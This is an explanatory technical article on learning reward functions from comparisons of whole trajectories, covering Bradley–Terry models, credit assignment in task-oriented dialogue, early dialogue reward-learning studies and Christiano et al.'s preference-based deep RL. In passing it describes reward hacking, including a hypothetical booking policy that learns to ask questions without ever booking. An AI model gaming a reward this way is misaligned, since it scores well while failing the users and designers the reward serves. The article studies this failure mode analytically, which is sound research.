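# Learning rewards from comparisons of whole trajectories, from games and robots to dialogue

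## What a comparison between two trajectories says about reward

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a way to train an agent when nobody can write down a good score for its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called a reward after each step and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. That works for a video game with a score counter, but it works badly for a robot that should scramble an egg or a booking system that should leave its callers satisfied, because the obvious reward formulas miss much of what people care about. People can often still watch two attempts and pick the better one. Preference-based methods collect many such choices, fit a reward function that would account for them, and train the agent on the fitted rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*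 (2017) to teach agents Atari games and simulated robot movements, and researchers have since applied it to dialogue systems and language models.

People compare whole stretches of behaviour, but the agent learns from a reward for every step. It therefore matters a lot how far a judgement of the whole stretch determines the reward for each step. The arithmetic behind the standard method gives a fairly exact answer, which depends heavily on which pairs people were given to compare.

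### A dialogue as a sequence of decisions

At each step an agent receives an observation and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses, nowadays usually a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible action. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one episode, and a segment is a short stretch cut from it, such as the clips of one to two seconds that Christiano and colleagues showed to their judges. A rollout is a trajectory that comes from running a given policy. The return is the sum of the step rewards along a trajectory or segment. (Many authors multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ below 1, so that they count for less. The sums below leave γ at 1.)

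Task-oriented dialogue, which is conversation meant to complete a task such as booking a hotel, fits this scheme fairly easily. In *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023) treat the system's response as the action. The state, the information that determines what can happen next, consists of the conversation so far and the user's goal. The system cannot see the goal, so its policy uses only the conversation so far. A whole conversation is a trajectory, and each turn by the system is a step.

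In these systems, an evaluation arrives only once the conversation is over. Feng and colleagues report that most earlier work used a hand-made reward, with a negative constant if the system missed the user's goal and a positive constant or zero if it met it. Suppose a twelve-turn conversation fails. The learner gets one negative number, which doesn't show which turns were at fault. Perhaps the system misread the date at turn 3 and the other eleven turns were faultless, but the learner could discover this only by comparing the conversation with many others, including some where the system got the date right. Working out how much each step contributed to the overall result is the problem of credit assignment. Researchers who train language models on mathematics run into it too. *VeriGate* (2026) describes rewards for the final answer as reliable where a trustworthy checker exists, but sparse,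 with no direct information about which intermediate steps helped.

The main reason not to label every turn is the number of judgements required. A per-turn label is a human or automatic judgement of a single turn, so a thousand conversations of twelve turns need 12,000 labels, while the same conversations shown in pairs need 500 comparisons. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), which is about reasoning rather than dialogue, calls step labels the gold standard for credit assignment but expensive, because an expert has to evaluate every step of every trajectory. Labels for single turns can also be harder to give. For example, whether it was wise to ask about the price range at turn 4 may depend on what the user wanted at turn 9. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) makes the related point that judging trajectories is much less demanding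 than judging single states or actions, because the judge can look directly at the outcome.

A reward model is a learned function that gives a number to each step, turn or reply. If judgements of whole dialogues are enough to train one, the system gets a reward at every turn without anyone having to label individual turns.

A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of someone or something attempting the task. Behavioural cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to copy the demonstrated actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and a policy can then learn from that reward. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded data, without new interaction, which suits dialogue because practice on real users is mostly impractical. Reward hacking is scoring well on the reward while failing at what the reward was meant to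 measure. It can happen with both hand-written and learned rewards, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that badly specified rewards for individual steps are easier to hack than rewards for outcomes.

### From returns to a probability

The usual link between returns and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking items from pairwise contests. Each player $i$ has a positive strength $w_i$ and beats player $j$ with probability $w_i/(w_i+w_j)$. If we define a player's score as $\beta_i=\log w_i$, the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ equal $\beta_i-\beta_j$, as *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) sets out. The probability of a win therefore depends only on the difference between the two scores.

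For trajectories, the return takes the place of the score. Let $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ be the reward model's number for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and let $\hat R(\tau)=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$ be the return of trajectory $\tau$. Then

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{\exp \hat R(\tau_1)}{\exp \hat R(\tau_1)+\exp \hat R(\tau_2)}=\sigma\big(\hat R(\tau_1)-\hat R(\tau_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

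The sign ≻ means that the judge prefers the trajectory on its left to the one on its right. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $\exp\hat R(\tau_1)$ gives the form on the right. If the two returns are equal, each trajectory has a 50% chance of being preferred. A trajectory whose return is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose return is three points higher has a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in rating points is likewise used to predict who wins. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) still starts from this formula. Some dialogue methods replace the exponential with another function or rank several conversations at once, but they keep the sum over turns.

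Fitting the reward model means choosing $\hat r$ so that its predicted probabilities match the recorded choices. The standard measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss. For one pair it is

$$\ell=-\mu\log P-(1-\mu)\log(1-P),$$

where $P$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers $\tau_1$, and the label $\mu$ is 1 if the judge chose $\tau_1$, 0 if the judge chose $\tau_2$, and ½ for a tie. The total loss adds this up over all pairs.

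Training moves the rewards slightly against the gradient of the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap $\hat R(\tau_1)-\hat R(\tau_2)$ is $P-\mu$, and every step's reward enters its return with weight one. So if the judge chose $\tau_1$, the update raises the reward of each step in $\tau_1$ by an amount proportional to $1-P$ and lowers the reward of each step in $\tau_2$ by the same amount, regardless of the step's position or content. A clumsy turn in the better conversation therefore gets as much credit from that pair as the turn that made it better.

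With a neural network the update changes shared weights $\theta$ instead of separate entries in a table:

$$-\nabla_\theta \ell=(1-P)\Big[\sum_{t\in\tau_1}\nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{t\in\tau_2}\nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The rewards the model assigns to similar turns then rise or fall together. This helps the model generalise, but it can also give credit to turns that are only superficially similar. The judge still gives only one number for each pair of trajectories.

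All of this assumes that people choose only by the sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute that in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They score a segment by its regret, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best ones available, and regret predicted their participants' choices better than the sum did. The difference matters most for short segments, where the sum ignores how promising the final state is. Knox and colleagues note that regret and the sum give identical predictions for trajectories that start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Complete dialogues come fairly close to meeting these conditions, though a user's replies always involve some chance.

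### One update on two short dialogues

Suppose a booking system has only three types of turn. Type A asks for a missing detail, type B books the right place, and type C is a pleasantry. The reward model currently assigns them rewards of 0.5, 1.0 and 0. A judge prefers the dialogue A-B-C to A-C-C, in which the booking never happens.

The returns are 1.5 and 0.5, so the model assigns the judge's choice a probability of σ(1) = 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. With a step size of 1, the update adds 1 − 0.731 = 0.269 to the reward for each turn in A-B-C and subtracts 0.269 for each turn in A-C-C. The net change for a turn type depends on how often it occurs in each trajectory.

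| Turn type | Reward before | Times in A-B-C | Times in A-C-C | Change | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (asks for a detail) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B (books the right place) | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | +0.269 | 1.269 |
| C (pleasantry) | 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.269 | −0.269 |

The returns are now 1.5 and −0.038, and the predicted probability rises to 0.823. B's gain and C's loss cancel in the better dialogue, leaving its return unchanged, so the whole improvement comes from lowering the return of the worse one.

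Pleasantries lost value here because the failed dialogue contained one more of them, though the judge may not have objected to them. The pair gives no information about A, since both dialogues contain exactly one question, but a different pair can. If the judge also prefers A-B-C to C-B-C, then from the same starting values the predicted probability of that preference is 0.622, and the update raises A by 0.378, lowers C by 0.378 and leaves B unchanged. Credit for single turns builds up from such differences across many pairs.

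The size of the learned reward difference also depends on how often judges disagree. If they saw A-B-C and A-C-C a hundred times and chose A-B-C in 73 of them, the pushes up and down would balance almost exactly at the original values. If they chose A-B-C all hundred times, no finite gap would minimize the loss, so the gap would keep growing until training stopped or a penalty on large values held it back. Perfectly consistent choices therefore reveal only the order of the rewards. Knox and colleagues give an example of the information this leaves out. A safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives either a positive reward or −10 with equal chance. A consistent judge ranks the positive outcome above the safe one and the safe one above −10 whether the positive reward is 9 or 11, but the risk is worth taking at 11 and not at 9.

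### What the comparisons leave open

Adding the same constant $c$ to the reward of every turn raises the total reward of a three-turn dialogue by $3c$. If the other dialogue in the pair also has three turns, its total rises by $3c$ too, so the gap between them and the predicted probabilities stay the same. Comparisons between trajectories of equal length therefore cannot reveal the constant. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, remove this ambiguity by convention, requiring the parameters of their reward function to sum to zero.

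When every episode has the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't affect the ranking of returns, because it shifts them all equally. Conversations end at different times, however, so the constant can change which policy is best. With the rewards 0.5, 1.0 and 0, booking straight away earns 1.0, asking once before booking earns 1.5, and asking twice earns 2.0, so a policy trained on them will keep asking questions. Subtracting 1 from every turn's reward changes these totals to 0, −0.5 and −1.0, and the best policy then books without asking anything. Both sets of rewards fit every equal-length comparison equally well. Knox and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a grid world in which each step to the goal has a reward of −1. If that reward is shifted to +1, the best policy avoids the goal for ever. They report that the problem arose "dramatically" in their own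 experiments.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to treat a finished episode as continuing through steps with a reward fixed at zero. A short trajectory then has as many steps as a long one, and a constant added to the real steps no longer cancels. Comparing dialogues of unequal length also gives evidence about the constant, but that evidence depends on the assumption that judges add up rewards. If people simply like brief conversations, or find long ones thorough, that preference affects the reward learned for every turn.

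The other gap is that comparisons cannot separate the rewards of turns that always occur together. Suppose that in all the recorded dialogues each question is followed by a correct booking, and no booking happens without a question. Then A and B appear equally often in every dialogue, so if one dialogue in a pair has one more A than the other, it also has one more B. The comparisons therefore provide information only about the sum of the two rewards. Splits of 0.5 and 1.0, of 1.5 and 0, or of −1 and 2.5 explain the data equally well, and more data of the same kind will not help. If training starts from zero with a separate number for each turn type, A and B receive the same updates and end with the same reward, whatever their real worth. With a neural network, the split depends on the network's starting point and on which turns it treats as similar.

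Zhu and colleagues put this in general form for rewards that are linear in known features of a step. In the booking example, the features are the turn types, and adding them up along a dialogue gives the counts in the table. Their bound on the error shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but it measures error only along directions in which the summed features of the paired trajectories differ. The paired dialogues never differ in the direction "more A and less B", so the bound does not cover errors in that direction. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same ambiguity for robot control with four pairs of five-step segments whose totals agree while the values of the steps differ widely. It attributes the problem to checking the model on whole segments during training and then using it to score single steps for the policy. *PAWS* instead weights all of a segment's actions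 by one total, which avoids arbitrary step values but gives up the finer signal that made a per-step reward attractive.

Getting the split wrong is sometimes harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what remains ambiguous about the reward after unlimited comparisons of all possible full trajectories, if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Apart from rewards for situations that can never arise, the only ambiguity is potential shaping, which attaches a number Φ to each state and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. When γ is 1, these changes cancel over the trajectory. For example, if Φ is 0.5 right after the first question and 0 everywhere else, the question in A-B-C now earns 1.0 and the booking 0.5. In A-C-C, the question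 earns 1.0 and the pleasantry after it −0.5. Both returns are unchanged.

Potential shaping never changes which policies are best for an agent that plans for the whole conversation, but it can change what an agent learns if the agent considers only the current turn, as some dialogue systems do. Feng and colleagues set the discount factor to zero to simplify training, so their policy seeks the highest reward for the current turn, and what it learns depends on how reward is divided among turns.

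The ambiguity in how reward is split between asking and booking is more dangerous than shaping. A reward of 1.5 for asking and 0 for booking fits recorded dialogues in which the two always occur together, but it is badly wrong for a dialogue with questions but no booking. Skalse and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming comparisons of every possible trajectory. Real data include only the trajectories that particular policies or people produced. A new policy trained on this reward could learn to ask questions without booking, since questions earn all the reward, and this would be a clear case of reward hacking.

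Comparing shorter pieces of trajectories leaves less ambiguity about the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people could compare fragments of any length, even a single step against nothing at all, their choices would determine every reward except those of impossible transitions, again assuming unlimited data and choices that follow the model exactly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that in practice, full trajectories may introduce credit assignment problems that shorter segments resolve. In dialogue, though, short segments can leave out the outcome, since two turns from the middle of a conversation seldom show whether the user managed to book the hotel.

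*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the length of the trajectory, provided that the data cover the situations a new policy will meet. The paper extends the analysis to Bradley–Terry comparisons, with an additional factor that grows exponentially in the range of possible returns. The guarantee covers how well the fitted rewards predict the returns of new policies, not whether the reward at each step is right. A reward model could be two points too high on one turn and two points too low on the next and still get every total right. Such cancellation is limited when many trajectories reach the same state by different routes and leave it by different routes, because errors before that state would have to cancel whatever errors come after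 it, and in general they cannot.

Their measure of coverage is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often that action appears in that state in the recorded data. If the policy asks and then fails to book, and no recording does so, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous. Dialogue also poses a problem when the state is the entire history, because only one route leads to each state and the argument about many routes does not apply. Jia and colleagues make the same point about language models that append each new token to the context, where covering the states comes close to covering whole trajectories. Feng and colleagues give their reward model a summary of what the user has asked for so far instead of the full history. Different conversations can then share a state, but the argument applies only if the summary keeps everything relevant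 to the rest of the conversation.

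## Rewards learned from rated and compared dialogues, 2011–2016

Dialogue researchers were learning rewards from judgements of whole conversations several years before Christiano and colleagues did it with deep networks. Since the late 1990s they had used reinforcement learning to choose what a telephone system should say next, but designers had to write the reward by hand. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, observe that designers mostly relied on experience and intuition. This is manageable for a booking system, where a designer can reward a completed booking and subtract a little for each turn, but harder for a system meant to listen sympathetically, which has no such end point to reward.

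### A formula for user satisfaction

One alternative to guessing was to fit a formula to users' ratings. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, defined the performance of a dialogue as

$$\text{Performance}=\alpha\,\mathcal N(\kappa)-\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal N(c_i).$$

Here κ measures how well the information exchanged matches what the task required, corrected for chance agreement. The costs $c_i$ are quantities such as the number of utterances or repairs, and $\mathcal N$ rescales each quantity to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Users fill in a satisfaction survey after each dialogue, and linear regression finds the weights that best predict their answers. The formula can then score new dialogues without a survey.

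In a worked example with invented data from 16 users, the weights were 0.40 for success and 0.78 for repairs, and together they explained 92% of the variance in satisfaction. The total number of utterances dropped out as a factor, partly because its correlation with the number of repairs was 0.91. Such a high correlation makes it hard to tell whether users dislike long dialogues or dialogues with many corrections. This is a milder form of the problem with turns that always occur together.

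Walker and colleagues also applied the weights to parts of a dialogue, such as the exchange that corrects a misheard departure city. This assumes that whatever predicts satisfaction with a whole dialogue also predicts the quality of its parts. They thought theories of dialogue structure supported the assumption, but wanted it tested.

The formula drew much criticism. El Asri and colleagues point out that a system often can't tell whether it has completed the user's task, and they cite Lars Bo Larsen's objection that the linear form had no theoretical or experimental grounding. Hajdinjak and Mihelič, in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), fitted the formula to two experiments with a weather information service, with 76 and 68 users. A hidden person handled speech understanding in both experiments and also chose the replies in the first. A program chose them in the second. When Hajdinjak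 and Mihelič predicted the survey answers about dialogue management, the two fitted formulas had no predictor in common. The formulas may have differed because the replies did, which would be a problem for using such a formula as a reward, since training changes the replies too. Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, in *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus* (2011), found that success and costs alone predicted satisfaction poorly in human conversations about library transactions. According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), researchers now use PARADISE mainly as a baseline.

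### From ratings to pairs

Meguro, Higashinaka and colleagues (2010), in *Controlling Listening-oriented Dialogue using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, studied conversations in which one person listens to another, where there is no task success to measure. They collected 1,260 typed conversations in Japanese about topics such as food and pets. Annotators labelled every sentence with one of 32 dialogue acts, such as a greeting, an expression of sympathy or a question about habits. An outside rater then scored each conversation from 1 to 7 for how much she would have felt listened to. To get a reward for single actions, Meguro and colleagues gave every action the score of its whole conversation.

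Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012), in *Dialog Control via Preference-learning based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same conversations, now with ratings from two annotators, but kept only the order of the ratings. They reasoned that a strict annotator may give a 3 where a lenient one gives a 6, even if both would rank the conversations the same way. They counted the higher-rated of two conversations as preferred when the ratings were at least two points apart, and ignored smaller differences as likely noise. Rating 500 conversations once gives up to 124,750 pairs, whereas an earlier method by Valdinei Freire da Silva and colleagues needed a person to judge new trajectories in every round of training.

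The features were very simple. The state $s$ was the speaker's latest dialogue act and the action $a$ was the listener's act. The reward $\theta(s,s')$ was a single number for each move from one speaker act to the next, so 32 acts allow at most 1,024 numbers. The predicted rating of a conversation τ was

$$\hat e(\tau)=\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}Q_\theta(s,a),$$

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Big[\theta(s,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}\sum_{s''}P(s''\mid s',a')\,\theta(s',s'')\Big].$$

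$Q_\theta$ is the reward the listener can expect over the next two moves after taking action $a$, if the following action is the best available. The predicted rating therefore depends on what each of the listener's acts usually leads to, regardless of what the speaker actually said next, so it isn't the return of the recorded conversation.

Training looks for the rewards that put as many pairs as possible in the right order. In each round, the algorithm

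1. computes $Q_\theta$ from the current rewards,
2. predicts a rating for every conversation and finds the pairs in the wrong order,
3. computes, for each of those pairs, how a change in the rewards would raise the preferred conversation's rating relative to the other's, and
4. adds up these gradients and updates the rewards with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method.

Pairs already in the right order have no influence, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model they would keep pushing the two scores apart. Doubling all the rewards also leaves every order unchanged, so the method doesn't determine their scale.

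Sugiyama and colleagues compared their method with two others. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning imitates recorded behaviour and can't use ratings, so it received only conversations rated 4 or higher. Profit sharing uses the ratings directly as rewards. In the harder of two tests, the algorithms learned from one annotator's ratings and then predicted the other annotator's ratings of 459 different conversations. The easier test used only conversations on which the annotators' ratings differed by at most one point. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

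| Source of the ratings | All conversations | Conversations with similar ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-learning method | 0.200 | 0.363 |
| Profit sharing | 0.069 | 0.218 |
| Maximum entropy | −0.001 | 0.285 |
| The other annotator | 0.211 | 0.817 |

The new method also ordered significantly more pairs correctly than the other methods in both tests. Sugiyama and colleagues concluded that it could serve as an automatic evaluator, since it came about as close to an annotator as the other annotator did. That is a weak standard in the first column, because the annotators agreed on the order of only 63% of pairs, and guessing gives 50%. In the second column, the method falls well short of the human figure, although that figure is high partly because of how the team selected the conversations.

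The training data also call for some caution. Real conversations contained few outright failures, so the researchers added 200 random sequences of dialogue acts with the lowest rating. Sugiyama (2016), in *Building Open-domain Conversational Agent by Statistical Learning with Various Large-scale Corpora*, reports that the easier test used 300 real conversations and 200 random ones, which formed 75,414 training pairs. Since 300 conversations can form at most 44,850 pairs, at least two fifths of the training pairs set a real conversation against a random one. Those comparisons teach the model more about what human conversation looks like than about what makes one listener better than another. The evaluation also used only recorded conversations, and nobody had yet talked to a system trained on the learned reward.

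### Spreading a score over the states

In a 2012 paper, El Asri and colleagues assumed that experts give each dialogue a score $P$ between −1 and 1, and proposed two ways to divide that score among the dialogue's steps.

The first, reward shaping, estimates a value $V(s)$ for each state from the scores of the dialogues that pass through it. The rewards are pure potential shaping, with $V$ as the potential and $V(s_0)$ added at the start, so a dialogue that ends at time $T$ has the return $\gamma^{T}V(s_T)$. A move earns a positive reward if it raises the predicted final score. But two dialogues of the same length that end in the same state get the same return, even if one was clumsier along the way. El Asri and colleagues acknowledge that the final state therefore has to be a good indicator of how well the dialogue went.

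The second method, distance minimisation, gives each type of transition its own reward and uses least squares to bring the discounted sum of rewards along each dialogue as close as possible to the dialogue's score. They tried both methods on 740 calls to a system that books technicians for faulty telephone lines, using ratings from callers instead of experts. They represented the system's eight decision points with nine states, plus one for callers who hung up.

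Least squares had no unique solution here. Decision point 5 always led back to point 3, so the transitions from 3 to 5 and from 5 to 3 always occurred together, and their rewards could not be separated using the scores. El Asri and colleagues obtained a single solution with Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises large weights, but the penalty adds no evidence about which of the two transitions callers valued.

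On 200 held-out calls, the predicted scores were off by an average of 0.31 with reward shaping and 0.29 with distance minimisation, on a scale two points wide. When the researchers replaced the callers' ratings with a formula computed from logged features of the call, the errors fell to 0.03 and 0.07. The original errors evidently came more from how the dialogues were described than from the fitting. For example, some callers accepted an appointment other than the one they had planned and gave the call a poor rating. The system recorded these calls as ordinary bookings, so both methods predicted scores that were too high for them and too low for the successful calls.

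*Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2013) tested whether rewards at every step help a system learn better than a single reward at the end, using 600 simulated dialogues about restaurants. The policy trained with reward shaping scored 0.13 ± 0.09, the one with distance minimisation 0.062 ± 0.10 and the one with only a final reward 0.007 ± 0.10. Both policies trained with step rewards scored higher, as hoped, but the 95% intervals overlap. Distance minimisation reproduced the ranking of whole dialogues slightly better than reward shaping (a rank correlation of 0.84 against 0.81) but produced a lower-scoring policy, so accuracy in ranking whole dialogues may be a poor guide to which step rewards train best.

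### Score-based inverse reinforcement learning

El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed distance minimisation into a general method with guarantees. Each state has a feature vector $\phi(s)$, and the reward is $\theta^\top\phi(s)$. Adding up the discounted features along a trajectory gives $\mu(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)$, which is a discounted count of visits if each state has its own feature. Given $n$ trajectories with scores $v_i$, the method solves

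$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(v_i-\theta^\top\mu(\tau_i)\big)^2.$$

The theory assumes that a score equals the true return plus random noise with mean zero. If the fitted reward predicts scores with an expected squared error at most ε above the best possible, then its average squared error on single states is at most

$$\frac{\lambda_M}{\lambda_m}\,\varepsilon.$$

This inequality shows fairly precisely how far scores for whole trajectories determine the rewards of single states. The number $\lambda_M$ depends on the features of single states. The number $\lambda_m$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\mu\mu^\top$, and measures how well the trajectories cover the combination of features they cover worst. If one state always follows another after the same number of steps, $\lambda_m$ is zero and the bound gives no information, even if the model predicts every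 score perfectly. Otherwise ε shrinks in proportion to the number of features divided by the number of trajectories.

Results on random artificial decision problems with 100 states agreed with the theory. With 500 scored trajectories, one standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm matched the method only if the demonstrator acted optimally in about 80% of states, and another only if the demonstrator did so in about 55%. Scores are therefore most useful when the recorded behaviour is mediocre, as it usually is in logs from a working system.

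El Asri and colleagues simulated a system that negotiates an appointment. They fitted a model to real users' ratings of 1,734 dialogues on a scale from 1 to 10, then used it to score simulated dialogues. After learning a reward from 1,500 scored dialogues, the system reached an average score of 8.446, against 8.266 for a hand-written policy. Dialogues shortened from 6.5 turns to 4.8, while the measure of task completion, which reflected how well the appointment suited both sides, fell from 0.878 to 0.790. El Asri and colleagues call this a better compromise. Users might agree, but no real user tried the new policy. The higher score came from the same model that had supplied the training scores, and that model used only four inputs: turns, speech recognition failures, recognition confidence and task completion.

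### Scores against comparisons

Regression on scores uses the size of the gap between two ratings, which is lost when dialogues are only ranked in pairs. A 7 against a 4 then counts the same as a 7 against a 1. Scores also suit ordinary users, who may rate a single call and never use the system again. El Asri and colleagues objected in 2013 that Sugiyama's method would need either each user to rate several dialogues or an outside annotator.

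The drawback of regression is that it fits the scores themselves, so the learned rewards depend on how judges use the rating scale. Suppose a lenient judge adds 3 points to every three-turn dialogue. A regression without a separate constant term will add 1 to the reward of each turn, which favours longer conversations. Comparisons drawn from that judge's ratings stay the same. El Asri and colleagues conceded in 2012 that it might be better to preserve the ranking of dialogues than to match their scores. Neither method can determine how to divide reward between turns that always occur together, because both use only the total reward of each dialogue.

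General methods for learning from preferences appeared in the same years, mostly designed for simulated control problems. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published *Preference-based policy learning* in 2011 and followed it with *APRIL* (2012). In their approach, the agent demonstrates a behaviour and an expert ranks it against the best one so far. The agent then fits a utility for whole behaviours and uses it to choose the next demonstration. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), showed an expert short runs of two policies from the same starting state. They used a Bayesian model of the expert's answers to choose each new pair, aiming to ask as few questions as possible, and tested the method on four benchmark problems. These methods can choose comparisons that resolve a remaining uncertainty, whereas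 the dialogue researchers had to use conversations already on record. But Wilson and colleagues wanted to find the expert's preferred policy, and Akrour and colleagues scored behaviours as wholes, so neither group had much need to work out the value of a single step.

The dialogue methods did try to infer a reward for each step, but only with rewards that were linear in hand-designed features, over state spaces of between ten and about eighty states. In Sugiyama's system, "Do you like curry?" counted as a question about a preference and had the same value as any other such question, including one the speaker had just answered. Small state spaces have the advantage that many conversations share the same states, which limits how far errors in the step rewards can cancel. Neural networks later removed the need for hand-designed features, first in the work of Christiano and colleagues and then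 in dialogue methods such as CASPI, which learns a reward for each turn from scores of whole dialogues.

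## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, 2017–2018

Early dialogue researchers defined their systems' states by hand, but this is impractical for an Atari game or a simulated robot that can move in dozens of ways. Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, instead gave neural networks the raw screen image or the robot's sensor readings and let them learn which features mattered. Deep reinforcement learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could rate, so a person judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour and the reward model scored the rest.

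### Three processes running at once

The system consists of three processes:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to increase the predicted reward.
2. A program cuts pairs of short clips from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person, who answers that the left one is better, that the right one is better, that they tie, or "can't tell".
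3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the answers, using the Bradley–Terry probability and the cross-entropy loss.

Policy training, the collection of human comparisons and the fitting of the reward model run asynchronously, so the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and had worked with changing rewards in earlier research.

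The clips last 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps) in the robot tasks and 1.7 seconds (25 steps) in Atari. Such lengths are still common. The human experiments in *STAIR* (2025) used clips of about one and two seconds. In Atari, judges first compare 500 pairs of clips from an untrained policy. After $T$ frames of training, the rate of new comparisons is roughly proportional to $5\cdot10^6/(T+5\cdot10^6)$, so it halves by five million frames. The reward model trains on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, which gives enough weight to the agent's newest behaviour.

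Christiano and colleagues also had to prevent the agent from learning about the goal by means other than the comparisons. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens, since a network could have read it. They also stopped episodes from ending on events such as the robot falling over, because the agent could have learned from the ending alone that falling matters. In most tasks they replaced the ending with a penalty in the true reward, which the agent had to discover through comparisons.

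Removing the endings also meant that adding a constant to every step's reward couldn't change which policy was best, though it can in booking dialogues. In an episode that never ends, the constant raises every policy's return equally.

### Making the reward model usable

The basic formula needed several additions, most of which deal with noisy answers or with the small number of them.

Christiano and colleagues shift and rescale the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, because comparisons don't determine the zero point, and consistent comparisons don't determine the scale either. Matthew Rahtz, who rebuilt the system independently, describes in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* how errors in normalising the rewards and the pixel data made training fail for a couple of months, even though the reward model's accuracy at predicting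 preferences looked fine throughout.

The next addition is for careless answers. Suppose the reward model puts one clip 10 points above another. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the worse clip a 0.00005 chance of being chosen, so a judge who presses the wrong key causes a loss of about 10. But people press wrong keys at a fairly constant rate, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability from $P$ to

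$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05.$$

No answer now has a probability below 5%, so the loss from a single answer cannot exceed −log 0.05, or about 3. In this example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap falls from about 1 to less than 0.001, so the mistake barely changes the rewards.

Ties push the two predicted returns together. The system discards pairs to which the judge answers "can't tell".

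Christiano and colleagues train an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. The policy's reward is the average of the three models' normalised predictions. For each model, they hold out about 37% of the data to check for overfitting, and they adjust a penalty on large weights to keep the error on the held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training error.

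The program also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the judge. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and selects those for which the three networks' predictions of the judge's choice differ most. If all three predict the same choice, the judge's answer will probably add little information.

### What the agents learned

Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a short description of the task, and for Atari they also played the game for five minutes. Christiano and colleagues told them to pick the clip "in which better things happen", to consider only events visible in the clip, and to ignore how the agent got into its situation. These instructions encourage judges to add up what happens within the clip, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, rather than consider how promising the final position looks.

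Answers took three to five seconds on average, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For comparison, the researchers used a synthetic judge, a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. Human answers were 50% to 100% as efficient as synthetic ones, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave positive values to any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. The agent then gets credit earlier, although the learned reward doesn't match how the task scores each step.

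Human labels did clearly better than synthetic ones on Ant, a four-legged robot. Labelers were instructed to prioritize standing upright, which was a better guide than the hand-written reward's bonus for staying upright.

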